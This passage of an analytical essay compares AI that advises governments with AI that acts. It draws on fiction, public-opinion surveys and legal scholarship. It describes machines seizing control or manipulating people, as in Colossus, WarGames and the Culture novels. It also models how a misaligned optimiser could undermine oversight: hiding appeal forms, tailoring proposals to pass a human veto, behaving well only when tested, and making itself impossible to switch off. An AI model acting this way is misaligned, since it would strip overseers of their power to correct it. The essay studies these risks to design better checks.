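WOPR next tries to find the launch codes and fire the missiles itself. No crews are left to refuse, and unplugging the computer would set off a launch. Falken and Lightman make it play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. People get their authority back only because WOPR applies the lesson to nuclear war and gives up control.

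### Rulers that people cannot see

In the Japanese animated series *Psycho-Pass* (2012–13), scanners constantly read citizens' mental states, and the Sibyl System scores how likely each person is to commit a crime. It also steers people into careers. Police officers carry guns that check a target's score, unlock only if it is high enough, and use lethal force if it is very high.

An officer still has to pull the trigger, so a human formally makes the decision. In the first episode, a new inspector, Akane Tsunemori, saves a kidnapped woman whose terror has pushed her score to a lethal level. Akane can spare a person whom Sibyl condemns, but her gun will not fire at anyone Sibyl clears. Shogo Makishima's score does not rise when he murders people, so her gun stays locked while he kills her friend in front of her.

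The public knows that Sibyl has power but thinks it is an impartial computer. It is in fact a network of human brains, many of them from criminals who, like Makishima, never registered as dangerous. When Sibyl finds another such person, it tries to recruit them, which removes an embarrassing exception and protects its reputation for accuracy. Sibyl is arguably a committee using a machine's reputation for neutrality, rather than a case of machine rule. Akane learns the secret and keeps it because she thinks society would collapse without Sibyl, though she warns the system that somebody will switch it off one day.

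Jonathan Nolan returned to machine rule in the third season of *Westworld* (2020), a series he created with Lisa Joy. A data company called Incite owns Rehoboam, a giant computer that predicts the course of people's lives and secretly directs them.

Caleb Nichols, an army veteran who works in construction, can't get a better job. Dolores, an android rebelling against the people who exploited her kind, shows him why. Rehoboam has predicted that he will kill himself, so the system treats him as a bad investment and shuts him out of opportunities. Being shut out gives him more reason to despair, which makes the prediction more likely to come true. Rehoboam's accuracy is therefore hard to judge, because limiting people's options makes their choices easier to predict.

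Engerraund Serac built the machine Rehoboam with his brother after a nuclear explosion destroyed Paris, their home city. He wants to save humanity from itself, and he locks away people who do not fit its predictions. He appears to control the machine until the finale, which reveals that he has been repeating words it feeds into his ear.

Dolores sends everyone their own file, and riots break out. Caleb eventually gains command of Rehoboam and orders it to erase itself, which it does. Serac has warned that Rehoboam's forecasts show the uprising ending in the collapse of civilisation. Caleb cannot check this, just as Finch could not check the case for killing Congressman McCourt.

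### A society that likes its machines

The Culture, in Iain M. Banks's novels, is a galactic civilisation of about thirty trillion people, most of them living on enormous artificial worlds. There is no money, nobody has to work, and people normally live for 350 to 400 years. Extremely powerful AIs called Minds run the starships and many of the worlds. This is the strongest favourable picture of machine rule in fiction, and Banks meant it to be attractive. In an interview with Jude Roberts (2014), he said his novels probably endorsed the Culture's point of view too much.

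In his essay *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks describes the setting's politics as a series of referendums. Anyone can propose a vote on any issue, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. An AI usually carries out the result, while the humans involved act as liaison officers. Passengers on a starship have less influence. Banks places their status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and adds that even the most arrogant ship pretends to listen when they ask for a detour to see a supernova.

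The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* concludes that the Culture has no real government and that all power remains with the Minds. That is too strong if the Culture's votes count, as Banks plainly intends. But the voters depend on the Minds to carry out their decisions and have no obvious way to make the Minds comply. Banks told Roberts that the Minds run "the really complicated stuff".

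In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Minds use that position to bring down a cruel empire that chooses its emperor through a game. A drone, a small robot with a mind of its own, helps the famous game-player Jernau Gurgeh cheat and then blackmails him, which pushes him into a mission to the empire. His success there causes the collapse the Minds intended. Banks writes that nothing in the Culture is compulsory, yet its machines manipulate Gurgeh as thoroughly as Asimov's Machines manipulate Villafranca.

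The Culture has remedies that the other stories lack. An AI with a dangerous personality must choose between a redesign, a smaller role and exile. People who dislike the Culture can leave, though they lose its technology. Before one war, ships and worlds that voted against fighting broke away and declared themselves neutral. The Minds also make mistakes and admit them. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture's interference causes a civil war on another world, and Banks told Roberts that the lesson makes later interventions more cautious.

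These remedies work because most Minds are decent. Banks explains that other AIs design them to want to live, to understand things and to enjoy existence. He thinks such beings would quite possibly help the civilisation that made them, but he offers this as a hope, without a method for achieving it. If most Minds turned bad together, voting and exile would offer little protection, since the Minds would run the votes and fly the ships.

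### Competence and the way back

| Story | What the machine does well | Its objective | How people could regain control |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Plans the world economy | Keeping humanity from harm, by its own interpretation | They probably can't, because it anticipates resistance |
| *Colossus* | Physics, strategy and catching saboteurs | Preventing war | Every attempt in the film fails |
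| *WarGames* | Simulates wars, but mistakes a game for a real one | Winning | The machine learns to stop |
| *Psycho-Pass* | Scores most minds, and hides its exceptions | Public order and its own survival | Somebody may switch it off in future |
| *Westworld* | Predicts lives that it also controls | Preventing the collapse of civilisation | Its commander can order it to erase itself |
| The Culture novels | Almost everything | A good life for its citizens | Individuals and whole worlds can leave |

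Asimov's Machines have the least formal power in these stories because they can only recommend, but they are among the hardest to remove because the world depends on them and they can anticipate opposition. Rehoboam controls far more of people's daily lives, but the right person can destroy it with a single order.

Most of these writers also make the machine very good at its job, so their characters argue about freedom more than about error.

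Asimov's "The Machine That Won the War" (1961) is a story about bad data. Humanity has just defeated an alien enemy, and the public credits Multivac, a vast computer that directed the war. Three of the men in charge meet in private. The chief programmer confesses that he received unreliable information, so he made up what he fed into the machine. The man who interpreted its answers confesses that he did not trust them and altered them. The director says that he suspected as much and made the final decisions by tossing a coin.

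## Have these stories changed what people believe about AI in government?

Stories may have made the public afraid of AI, as people who complain about *The Terminator* often assume. They may also reflect fears that people already had, or supply examples for arguments without changing anyone's opinion. All three could be true at once, and each needs different evidence.

Researchers who want to show that stories reflect a fear have to find that fear outside the stories, ideally before the stories appeared. They can show that stories supply examples by recording people using them. Proving that stories change opinions is much harder. Researchers have to compare people who have seen a story with similar people who haven't, and those who choose to watch films about robots probably differ from everyone else to begin with. The best test is to choose at random who watches.

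### Fears older than computers

Unease about a machine that only answers questions is centuries old. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* describes rumours that the medieval scholars Roger Bacon and Robert Grosseteste had made a bronze head that could answer any question. The head is an oracle in Bostrom's sense, but in the tales things go wrong and it is destroyed, sometimes by a terrified layperson.

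The review grew out of four workshops in 2017 and 2018, which brought together more than 150 experts, including AI researchers, film scholars and politicians. One presentation, based on a database of over 100,000 film subtitles, found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI. Members of the public had raised the same theme when the Society invited them to discuss machine learning with scientists. This overlap could arise because films reflect public fears or because they cause them.

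The Royal Society states flatly that narratives have effects in the real world. It bases this on discussions at its workshops, including the experience of people who had been through the public disputes over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change. It says its review is not a systematic survey of the research, so the claim is more informed opinion than measurement.

Comparing countries might help show whether stories change what people believe about AI. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the aggressive machines of Western stories with Japanese ones, which are more often friends or tools, such as the robot cat Doraemon. But Japan and the West differ in many other ways, so a difference in public opinion would not prove that the stories caused it.

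Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, of the research centre that ran the project with the Society, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted what they found into four pairs of a hope and a matching fear. For example, they paired the hope for a life free of work with the fear of becoming redundant.

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal turned these hopes and fears into eight statements and presented them to 1,078 members of the British public in an online survey. They weighted the answers to represent the UK population. Four of the statements appear below, slightly shortened.

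| "AI might..." | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely | Thought it unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| make daily life easier by doing more tasks for us | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| make us over-reliant on machines and replace humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| strengthen our military power with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
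| enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |

The last statement is more or less the plot of *Colossus*, and almost half of the respondents were concerned about it. Slightly more were concerned about relying on machines too much, which is closer to Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict". Cave and colleagues asked whether people had heard each idea "in the media or in conversation", so the answers don't show whether they heard it from films, newspapers or friends.

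### Examples to argue with

The same survey asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. A quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. The film *AI: Artificial Intelligence* came up six times and *The Terminator* twice.

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, got a very different result in Budapest. They interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None were studying science or technology. Fifty brought up science fiction spontaneously, although only 15 said they liked it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight denied that science fiction had influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it.

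Much of the gap between 14 in 622 and 50 in 60 probably comes from the different questions. People asked for a short definition of AI have little reason to mention a film. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed each student for 30 minutes to an hour, and asked them to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students expected to happen.

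The students found bad futures easy to imagine. About a third used a story's title as shorthand, and one answered simply, "Like the Matrix!" Another pictured robots running "a kind of dictatorship" over people. The good futures they described were vaguer and mostly domestic, with machines that cook, clean and wash the dishes.

Few students expected the films to come true. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, two called it highly realistic, and most thought it contained some truth that film-makers had exaggerated for drama. Many put the worst outcomes a century or two away. A few found the films so gloomy that they became more positive about AI in reaction. The students interviewed after ChatGPT appeared relied less on films and more on their own experience, and talked more about misinformation, jobs and the fairness of automated decisions.

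Vicsek and Pinter conclude that science fiction shapes what people can picture more than what they expect. They studied sixty students in one city, who cannot represent the public, but the distinction is useful for thinking about AI in government. A student can describe a machine dictator by naming a film, but Vicsek and Pinter report no equally familiar picture of a machine that gives ministers sound advice. They also point out that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film plot.

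Fiction comes up constantly in the debate over autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets with no further human decision. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), was "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate". The political scientist Charli Carpenter studied this in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) by interviewing leading campaigners and attending their events.

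Some of these references may have little to do with persuasion. Carpenter, in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, suggests that a silly film reference can ease the tension in an ugly argument and remind opponents that they belong to the same nerdy group. She adds that journalists and independent bloggers, not the organisations campaigning for a ban, introduced most of the science fiction.

### Do the films change minds?

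Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young tested the effect on the public in an experiment published in 2018, which they describe on the politics site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which popular science fiction films and series they had seen from a list. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that fictional robots would be fresh in their minds. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" in the survey affected the answers.

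Neither the reminder nor the label made a significant difference across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder increased opposition only among the most devoted viewers. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned fiction. Carpenter had reported in an earlier blog post that the label also made no difference to support for a ban campaign. She argued that campaigners were channelling a concern the public already had.

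This is good evidence that a frightening label or a quick reminder of *The Terminator* does not turn the public against a weapon. It is much weaker evidence about the films themselves, because Young and Carpenter randomised who got the reminder, not who had seen the films. *The Terminator* came out in 1984. If it made most Americans slightly more wary of armed machines, both halves of a sample drawn more than thirty years later would already share that wariness, so comparing them would not reveal the film's effect. The link with heavy viewing may exist because people who already worry about machines seek out films about them.

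Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) found in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI. Other surveys link watching it to support for gene editing and therapeutic cloning. Even a horror story can promote an invention, as *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) did for virtual reality. But science fiction fans who welcome AI can still object to a machine that decides whom to kill.

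In at least one experiment that controlled what people watched, participants who saw a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role understood such robots more clearly afterwards than those who saw a different film. But understanding what a humanoid robot is has little to do with deciding whether one should govern. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of English-language research published up to 2025, finds that science fiction's effect on lay people is complex and depends heavily on context. There appears to be no randomised trial of a film or series about machine government.

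### Two presidents and two films

A film can also affect policy through a single viewer. At a White House meeting on 8 June 1983, Ronald Reagan asked a room of cabinet members and congressmen whether anyone had seen *WarGames*. Nobody had, so he described the plot at length, according to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan*.

According to the journalist Fred Kaplan in the New York Times' *WarGames and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), Reagan then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". Reagan's question led to a series of interagency memos and studies, and 15 months after asking it he signed a classified directive, NSDD-145. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145*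 (2016) calls it the first White House policy directive on hacking. The directive required a coordinated effort to protect the government's telecommunications and computer systems.

This is stronger evidence of influence than most anecdotes offer, because the film prompted a question and the answer led to a policy. But if Vessey had found the computers secure, there would have been little reason for a directive. Officials could also have found the weakness without the film, so they might have acted on it eventually.

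Reagan's question to Vessey and the directive that followed both concerned the film's teenage hacker, not the computer that replaces the launch crews. This is the best-documented case of a film about machine authority changing government policy, and the policy it changed was on computer security.

Joe Biden's case is less clear. He watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, at Camp David before he signed an executive order setting guardrails for AI in October 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who watched it with him, as saying that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

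Two days later, another Fortune (2023) article repeated the quotation but reported that the film "helped inspire" the order, which goes further than Reed did. Biden had already spent months on the subject. The earlier Fortune (2023) article describes two meetings of his science advisory council and two of his Cabinet on AI, as well as sessions with technology executives and civil society groups. The Entity may have increased Biden's concern, but Reed's remark does not show that it was a cause of the order.

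### Who watched Person of Interest, and how they use it

*Person of Interest* had a large audience, averaging about 14.3 million American viewers in its first season and about 16 million in its second. The final season averaged 6.1 million, and 6.5 million watched the last episode when it was broadcast.

Samaritan does not come online until the end of the third season, so the early audiences were mostly watching a crime drama about a helpful machine. By the time of the final fight between the two AIs, more than half of the viewers had left. Broadcast figures leave out people who found the series later through streaming, but even a complete count would only show how many people watched, not whether the series influenced them.

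Writers do use the series in arguments about real algorithms. In a 2018 post for a law journal at the University of Richmond, Brandon Larabee begins with the Machine and then turns to the algorithms that police and courts use. He describes the Machine as unfailing unless someone interferes with it, whereas critics accuse the real systems of racial bias. Grondin and Hogue object to the Machine's accuracy, but Larabee uses it as a standard that real systems fail to meet.

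Soave's short *Reason* article, *Man vs. Machine vs. Machine*, finds countless examples in *Person of Interest* of the folly of letting government sacrifice liberty for security. *What Has Become a Reality in Person of Interest* (2024), a fan's blog post, calls the series a "prescient warning" and matches its inventions to predictive policing and citywide camera networks. Gizmodo's *Person of Interest Shows Us Why Stephen Hawking Is Worried About AI* connects the AI Samaritan's move against the US government with an open letter in which scientists urged care in developing AI.

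Of these four, only the Gizmodo piece is mainly about a machine taking power. The others use the series to discuss surveillance and crime prediction, where the Machine and Samaritan are much alike. The series also probably did not change these writers' minds. The columnist at a libertarian magazine, for example, probably already preferred liberty to security.

It is plausible that *Person of Interest* has influenced public intuition about AI, but no published study appears to have isolated its effect on viewers. A simple experiment could test this. Researchers could show some people "The Cold War", the episode in which the two AIs debate, and show others an unrelated drama, then ask both groups some weeks later how much authority an AI should have.

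### What a survey question can measure

A few words in a survey about AI in government can determine whether people imagine an advisor or a ruler. The British statement that AI might enable computers to become "more powerful than us" could describe either. An advisory system that reasoned better than every minister would be more powerful in one sense but would still have no authority. The 45% who were concerned may have been thinking of superior intelligence, machines in command, or both.

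Cave and colleagues had similar problems with other statements. They had classed smarter weapons as a hope, but twice as many people were concerned as excited. They also acknowledge that they combined fears about jobs and relationships in one sentence, so the answers don't distinguish worry about unemployment from worry about loneliness.

Wording made less difference in Young and Carpenter's survey, where opposition to autonomous weapons was high whatever the weapons were called. One likely reason is that respondents knew which power the machine would have and could object to it on principle. Many gave moral or tactical reasons for their fear. The power to kill is an extreme case, so someone who would deny it to a machine might still welcome an AI's advice on a budget or let one issue parking permits.

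A poll question about replacing politicians with AI also measures what people think of politicians. In the British survey, 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Asked to explain, one person wrote that "politicians and business never listen", and others thought the government was too weak to control the companies building AI. People who feel this way might tell a pollster they would prefer an algorithm to their representatives without having much confidence in algorithms.

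One way around these problems is to change a single feature of the AI and keep everything else the same. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes experiments that do this. Participants read about an AI called Corion. One experiment varied whether the text described Corion as autonomous, and another, which recruited 276 American adults, varied whether the text described it as sentient. The account of Corion's working day stayed the same, as did the questions about the harm participants expected and how cautious they felt about AI.

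A pollster could adapt the method to government by asking people about three versions of an AI that sets hospital budgets, all with the same record of accuracy. In the first, the minister must approve each budget; in the second, she has a week to veto it; in the third, it takes effect at once. If support fell sharply from one version to the next, the public would be distinguishing between advice and rule. If support barely changed, people would be reacting to the idea of AI in government, whatever its formal powers.

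## Which checks bind an advisor and fail against a system that acts?

Suppose the three hospital-budget systems in that imaginary poll existed and all made the same mistakes. A bad budget from the version that needs approval would go to the minister first, while one from the version that takes effect at once would go straight to the hospitals. People who want to keep AI in an advisory role usually rely on this difference when they argue that a human should have the final say. Their full argument has seven steps.

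1. Any system that proposes decisions will sometimes propose harmful ones, because it makes errors or because its objective is misaligned.
2. A harmful proposal from an advisor has no effect until a person adopts it. She can refuse it, delay it, ask for reasons or seek a second opinion. If she adopts it, the people it hurts can sue, and voters can remove her or the government she serves.
3. A competent reviewer stops some of the harmful proposals.
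4. A system with direct authority puts its choices into effect without her.
5. So if a system moves from advising to acting and nothing else changes, more of its harmful choices take effect.
6. An optimiser with a misaligned objective scores better when nothing obstructs it, so it ranks plans that weaken an obstacle above plans that leave the obstacle alone.
7. Direct authority gives it more ways to carry out such plans, so its errors also become harder to correct.

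The steps about review apply to any software, even MiDAS, but the last two apply only to optimisers.

Those last steps don't require a machine to have ambition or fear. A benefits system might have the objective of reducing total payments. Claimants win back some of the money on appeal, so refusing claims and hiding the appeal form saves more than refusing claims alone. A system that searches for savings will therefore hide the form if it can change it. A route planner will never sabotage an auditor, because it can only choose routes. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes an AI agent that helps write the rules that apply to it. The agent might draft lenient cryptocurrency regulations, which would clear the way for its own online transactions.

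### What happens to each check

| Check | When the AI advises | When the AI acts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An official can say no before anything happens | Disappears, except where the system needs people to carry out its choices |
| Delay | Nothing happens while she waits | Disappears, unless designers build in a waiting period |
| Reasons | She can withhold approval until the reasons satisfy her | Weakens, because the choice no longer waits for the answer |
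| Second opinion | She can consult somebody else first | Weakens, because it usually comes after the event |
| Lawsuit | Courts can strike down the decision and hold her office responsible | Survives, but only after the harm and with less power to deter |
| Election | Voters can remove whoever took the advice | Survives on paper, and weakens if the state needs its citizens less |

The official who receives the advice is rarely the only person who can refuse, because a minister's order passes through many people before it reaches the public. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), the legal scholars O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan discuss a hypothetical from a Supreme Court dissent in which a president orders commandos to assassinate a political rival. Human soldiers have a legal duty to refuse and may face prosecution if they obey. A team of AI agents trained only to be loyal might carry out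 the order. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites a real case from 2024, when several South Korean commanders disobeyed orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse.

In both examples the danger is an AI that obeys a human leader too faithfully, which is a different problem from a misaligned objective. But a ruling AI would also benefit if software replaced human workers. Samaritan depends on thousands of human operatives, any of whom could refuse an order. A system that sends its orders to other software doesn't run that risk.

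Forethought also counts the slowness of a large bureaucracy as a restraint on leaders, and expects AI to remove much of it. Kolt worries that AI agents could change rules faster than people can learn them. Designers can restore some of the delay by making a system wait before it acts.

Requiring a system to give reasons is a more hopeful case. A 2023 column on the site of the Japanese research institute RIETI complained that nobody knows how an AI decides and that it cannot explain itself. Current systems write out their reasoning at length, and Forethought thinks this could make them easier to audit than people, since other AI systems can search the records for suspicious behaviour. Establishing that the written reasoning produced the choice is harder. Even an honest explanation protects people only if someone who reads it has the power to intervene.

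A second opinion may also fail because the checker shares the first system's errors. Kolt expects most AI agents in law and government to run on a handful of underlying models, so a department could buy one tool to draft rulings and another to check them, and get the same model's opinion twice. That would weaken an advisory arrangement too. Human checkers avoid this problem, but Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that they can keep up with software that works at superhuman speed and scale. He sees promise in AI monitors, but points out that monitoring only identifies problems and somebody still has to stop them.

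Courts keep more of their power than any other check. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) considers an AI agent in a government department that unlawfully raises a debt, refuses a benefit or cancels a licence. A court can set the result aside. If no authorised officer adopted the output, there may have been no valid decision at all. This helps a claimant who wants the debt cancelled, but is less useful for finding the person responsible. Many governments and officials are also immune from damages claims, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan note of the United States. Courts are slow, too. The MiDAS settlement came years after the state had garnished people's wages.

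One proposed fix is to give AI agents legal duties without legal rights. O'Keefe et al. (2025) argue that this makes sense for anything that can reason about the law and adjust its behaviour, and that developers and users should also remain responsible. A court would then have a standard for judging what the AI did and someone to hold liable for it.

Voters can remove the government that installed an AI system, but not the system itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives two reasons to expect this check to be weaker in practice than in law. Elected bodies may keep their formal powers yet struggle to control the many AI systems that carry out policy. The state may also have less reason to please its citizens. Governments funded by oil instead of taxes tend to listen to the public less, and a government that no longer needs human clerks, soldiers or police might do the same.

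### When a veto is worth having

Giving an AI direct authority removes people's power to refuse what it proposes more completely than it removes any other check. That veto has a drawback, because the person who holds it will sometimes block good ideas.

Take 100 proposals. Of these, 95 are good and add 1 unit of benefit each. The other 5 are harmful and cost *L* units each. If all of them take effect, the total is 95 − 5L. Now add a reviewer who stops a share *c* of the harmful proposals and wrongly stops a share *f* of the good ones. The total becomes

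95(1 − f) − 5L(1 − c)

The veto pays when this is larger than the total without it, which simplifies to

5cL > 95f

The left side is the harm she prevents and the right side is the benefit she loses. Suppose she stops half of the harmful proposals (c = 0.5) and one in ten of the good ones (f = 0.1). She prevents 2.5L units of harm and loses 9.5 units of benefit, so her veto does more good than harm only if L is above 3.8. If a harmful decision does twice as much damage as a good one does benefit, the office would do better without her. If it does ten times as much, her veto produces a net gain of 15.5 units.

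The result depends heavily on how good she is at spotting harm. Here is the break-even point if she goes on blocking one good proposal in ten:

| Share of harmful proposals she stops (c) | The veto pays if each harmful proposal costs more than |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 1% | 190 |
| 0% | It never pays |

At 10% she stops good and harmful proposals at the same rate, so she might as well choose at random. Her veto then does more good than harm only when L is above 19. But at that level the 100 proposals together do more harm than good, so switching the system off would be better than reviewing its output. A veto is therefore useful only if its holder can tell good proposals from bad ones. If she signs everything, c and f are both zero and her veto has no effect.

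These calculations don't include her time. If each review takes time worth 0.05 units, 100 reviews take 5 units, and the break-even point in the original example rises from 3.8 to 5.8. It is reasonable to let the software act on decisions where a mistake does little harm, such as a parking permit.

Experiments would have to establish how large c is in practice, but the example shows why irreversible harm and optimisation matter. Irreversible harm raises L, and some harms, such as a death, can never be reversed. Suppose a bad decision does 0.5 units of harm a month for as long as it stands. If someone reverses it after four months, L is 2, and the veto isn't worth having. If it stands for ten years, L is 60, and the benefits of even a mediocre reviewer are many times greater than the drawbacks.

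Courts, auditors and voters mostly work by limiting how long a bad decision lasts. If an optimiser weakens them, bad decisions last longer. Decisions that looked safe to automate because somebody could always undo them can become harmful once the reviewer is gone.

### Proposals that are built to pass

Optimisation can also lower c. In the 1980s a program called EURISKO won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships, which let the rest of its fleet move faster. VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence as a central banker* retells the story to show that a machine with a fixed objective can reach it by means no human admiral would consider. An admiral who had to approve the plan would have stopped it at once. A veto works well in such cases because bizarre solutions are easy to catch if someone reviews them.

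A system that chooses proposals for their chance of approval is harder to catch. Suppose there are three ways to present a harmful proposal, and the reviewer has an even chance of seeing through each. If the system submits one at random, she stops half of the harmful proposals. If it can predict her reaction and submit a version she will approve, she stops a proposal only if she would see through all three versions, which happens one time in eight. The veto is now worthwhile only if L is above 15.2, up from 3.8. With ten versions, she would stop fewer than one in a thousand.

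Real reviewers are less helpless than this, because someone who understands why a proposal is harmful will probably object however it is worded. Her chances of catching each version are therefore not independent. But selection still lowers c somewhat whenever she judges by anything other than the harm itself. Designers can cause this just by rewarding the system for proposals that win approval, even if the system has no intention of deceiving her. The VoxEU column cites the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Approved proposals might be mostly good before anything selects for approval and much worse afterwards.

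In the most extreme case, human reviewers would not notice what the system was doing. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, whom Kolt quotes, imagines an AI with all the world's financial data, all its laws, and the goal of making as much profit as it legally can. He expects some of the tricks it found to be beyond human comprehension, so nobody would realise they were happening. Requiring a human signature on each trade would therefore make very little difference.

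A skilled enough optimising advisor can make the human veto worthless while leaving it formally in place, as Asimov's Machines do with the officials who consult them. This is a problem for defenders of advisory AI, because withholding direct authority protects people from an AI's errors only while someone can still recognise those errors.

### The example of agencies, central banks and courts

The argument also has to explain why people already accept so many institutions that act without a minister's approval. Central banks set interest rates, courts issue binding rulings and regulators fine companies. But statutes limit their powers, judges review their decisions, legislatures control many of their budgets, and there are procedures for removing the people in charge. A governing AI could operate under the same kinds of restraint.

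Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, develops this comparison from American administrative law. An agency usually knows more about its field than the legislature that created it or the judges who review it, but it can drift from its purpose, sometimes because outside interests capture it. An expert AI with a misaligned objective poses a similar problem. The legal safeguards are delegating only limited powers, requiring agencies to give their real reasons and letting the public comment on new rules. A judge who cannot tell whether an agency reached the right answer can still check whether it considered the evidence. In the veto example, these procedures would raise c without making the reviewer an expert.

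Institutions can also lose one check and keep the rest. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes two US Supreme Court rulings of 29 June 2026. One held that the president must generally be able to dismiss the heads of executive agencies at will. The other kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, who serve fourteen-year terms. The president can remove them only for cause, after notice and a hearing. A Fed governor is much harder to dismiss than the head of an ordinary agency, but must still obey the law.

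These checks have a mixed record, though. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which governments need expert agencies to handle complicated problems, but the expertise makes the agencies hard to oversee. Courts and legislatures respond by adding procedures, which make government even harder to follow. The US Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number in its standard for fine particles, after processing 700,000 comments. Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens once admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo hopes AI will help by letting judges, legislators and citizens query enormous records with little effort. If it does, AI could help people apply the same checks that it strains.

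In Caputo's own examples of delegation to AI, a person still makes the biggest decisions, and the AI only advises on them. In one, an AI works out how capable a new model must be before its developer has to test it thoroughly for danger, but an accountable human might still accept or reject that threshold. In another, an AI decides how a company should deploy its safety testers, and a human signs off on very large shifts.

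### What those checks assume about officials

The checks on agencies depend on facts about the people who staff them that are not written into any statute. Officials are slow and numerous, they dislike punishment, and they can do very little without other people's cooperation.

Taking three years to change one number is slow, but it gives companies, campaigners and judges time to object. A court that takes six months to hear a case can restrain an agency that makes a few major rules a year, but it would have much more trouble restraining a system that revised its rules every night.

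A large staff acts as a check because its members disagree. A department of ten thousand people contains some who will leak a document, stall or resign, but ten thousand copies of one model may all make the same choice.

Punishment is even harder to apply to an AI. The RIETI column points out that central bankers may have to testify to a legislature, and can lose their jobs, reputations or freedom. An AI might go through a similar process, but "it will not care". Kolt explains why giving an AI something to lose could backfire. One that valued money would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled somebody else's, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. Penalties would also not fix incompetence, which he thinks is often the real fault.

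Like an AI, a company cannot be imprisoned, but the law still influences it through the people who own and run it. The law could similarly reach a governing AI through its developers and the department that uses it. People can also retrain a faulty AI, which they cannot do to a faulty official. Kolt lists modifying and destroying an AI among the possible sanctions, but warns that people may become unable to impose them on systems more capable than themselves.

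The most serious difference between a governing AI and an agency is dependence. An agency needs staff, money and the cooperation of other offices, but those offices may come to need a governing AI. The VoxEU column imagines an AI at the Bank of England, called BoB, that does its job very well on 999 days out of 1,000. Trust grows, and the bank stops maintaining alternatives. Then BoB does something unacceptable in a crisis, and its supervisors find that switching it off could endanger critical systems. Similarly, Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, argues that traders can wait when a circuit breaker suspends trading on a stock exchange, but a financial system that needs AI to function cannot just pause it. An advisor can create this kind of dependence too, although officials who still make the decisions will keep some practice at making them.

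Designers and legislators could restore some of the missing checks by slowing a system down, splitting its work between unrelated models and keeping staff trained to take over. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund AI agents for surveillance, prosecution and policing only after the government has shown in tests that the agents refuse to break the law. They acknowledge that an agent might behave lawfully in a test and differently when nobody is watching. Forethought adds that obedience to a human user would not be enough, since an AI that perfectly obeyed a coup leader would be a catastrophe.

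These safeguards have to be in place before the system takes charge. A misaligned optimiser that could change its own waiting period or its auditors' access would rank plans that did so above plans that didn't. The comparison with agencies shows that direct authority can be compatible with real checks, but the checks that work on human officials cannot simply be copied for an AI system.

### Exposure to error

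The argument shows that the same mistakes reach people more often when nobody has to approve the system's decisions, and last longer if the system can weaken whatever would correct them. It does not settle whether an advisor or a system that acts makes fewer mistakes, or whether a machine could ever have a right to rule.

Even the difference in exposure depends on the reviewer. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), she needs adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. She also needs independence. A referee whose manager counts completed cases has a reason to approve, and one who asks the model to check its own draft has not really checked it.

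Without those conditions the ranking can reverse. Suppose two offices each face five harmful AI decisions, each of which does 0.5 units of harm a month, as before. In the first office the AI only advises, and a hurried reviewer stops 10% of the harmful proposals. Nobody looks at the rest again for ten months, so they do 22.5 units of harm on average. In the second office the AI acts alone, but auditors find and reverse each harmful decision after two months, which limits the total harm to 5 units. The second office is safer as long as its auditors keep the power to reverse what the AI does.

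## Do people really decide when a machine advises them?

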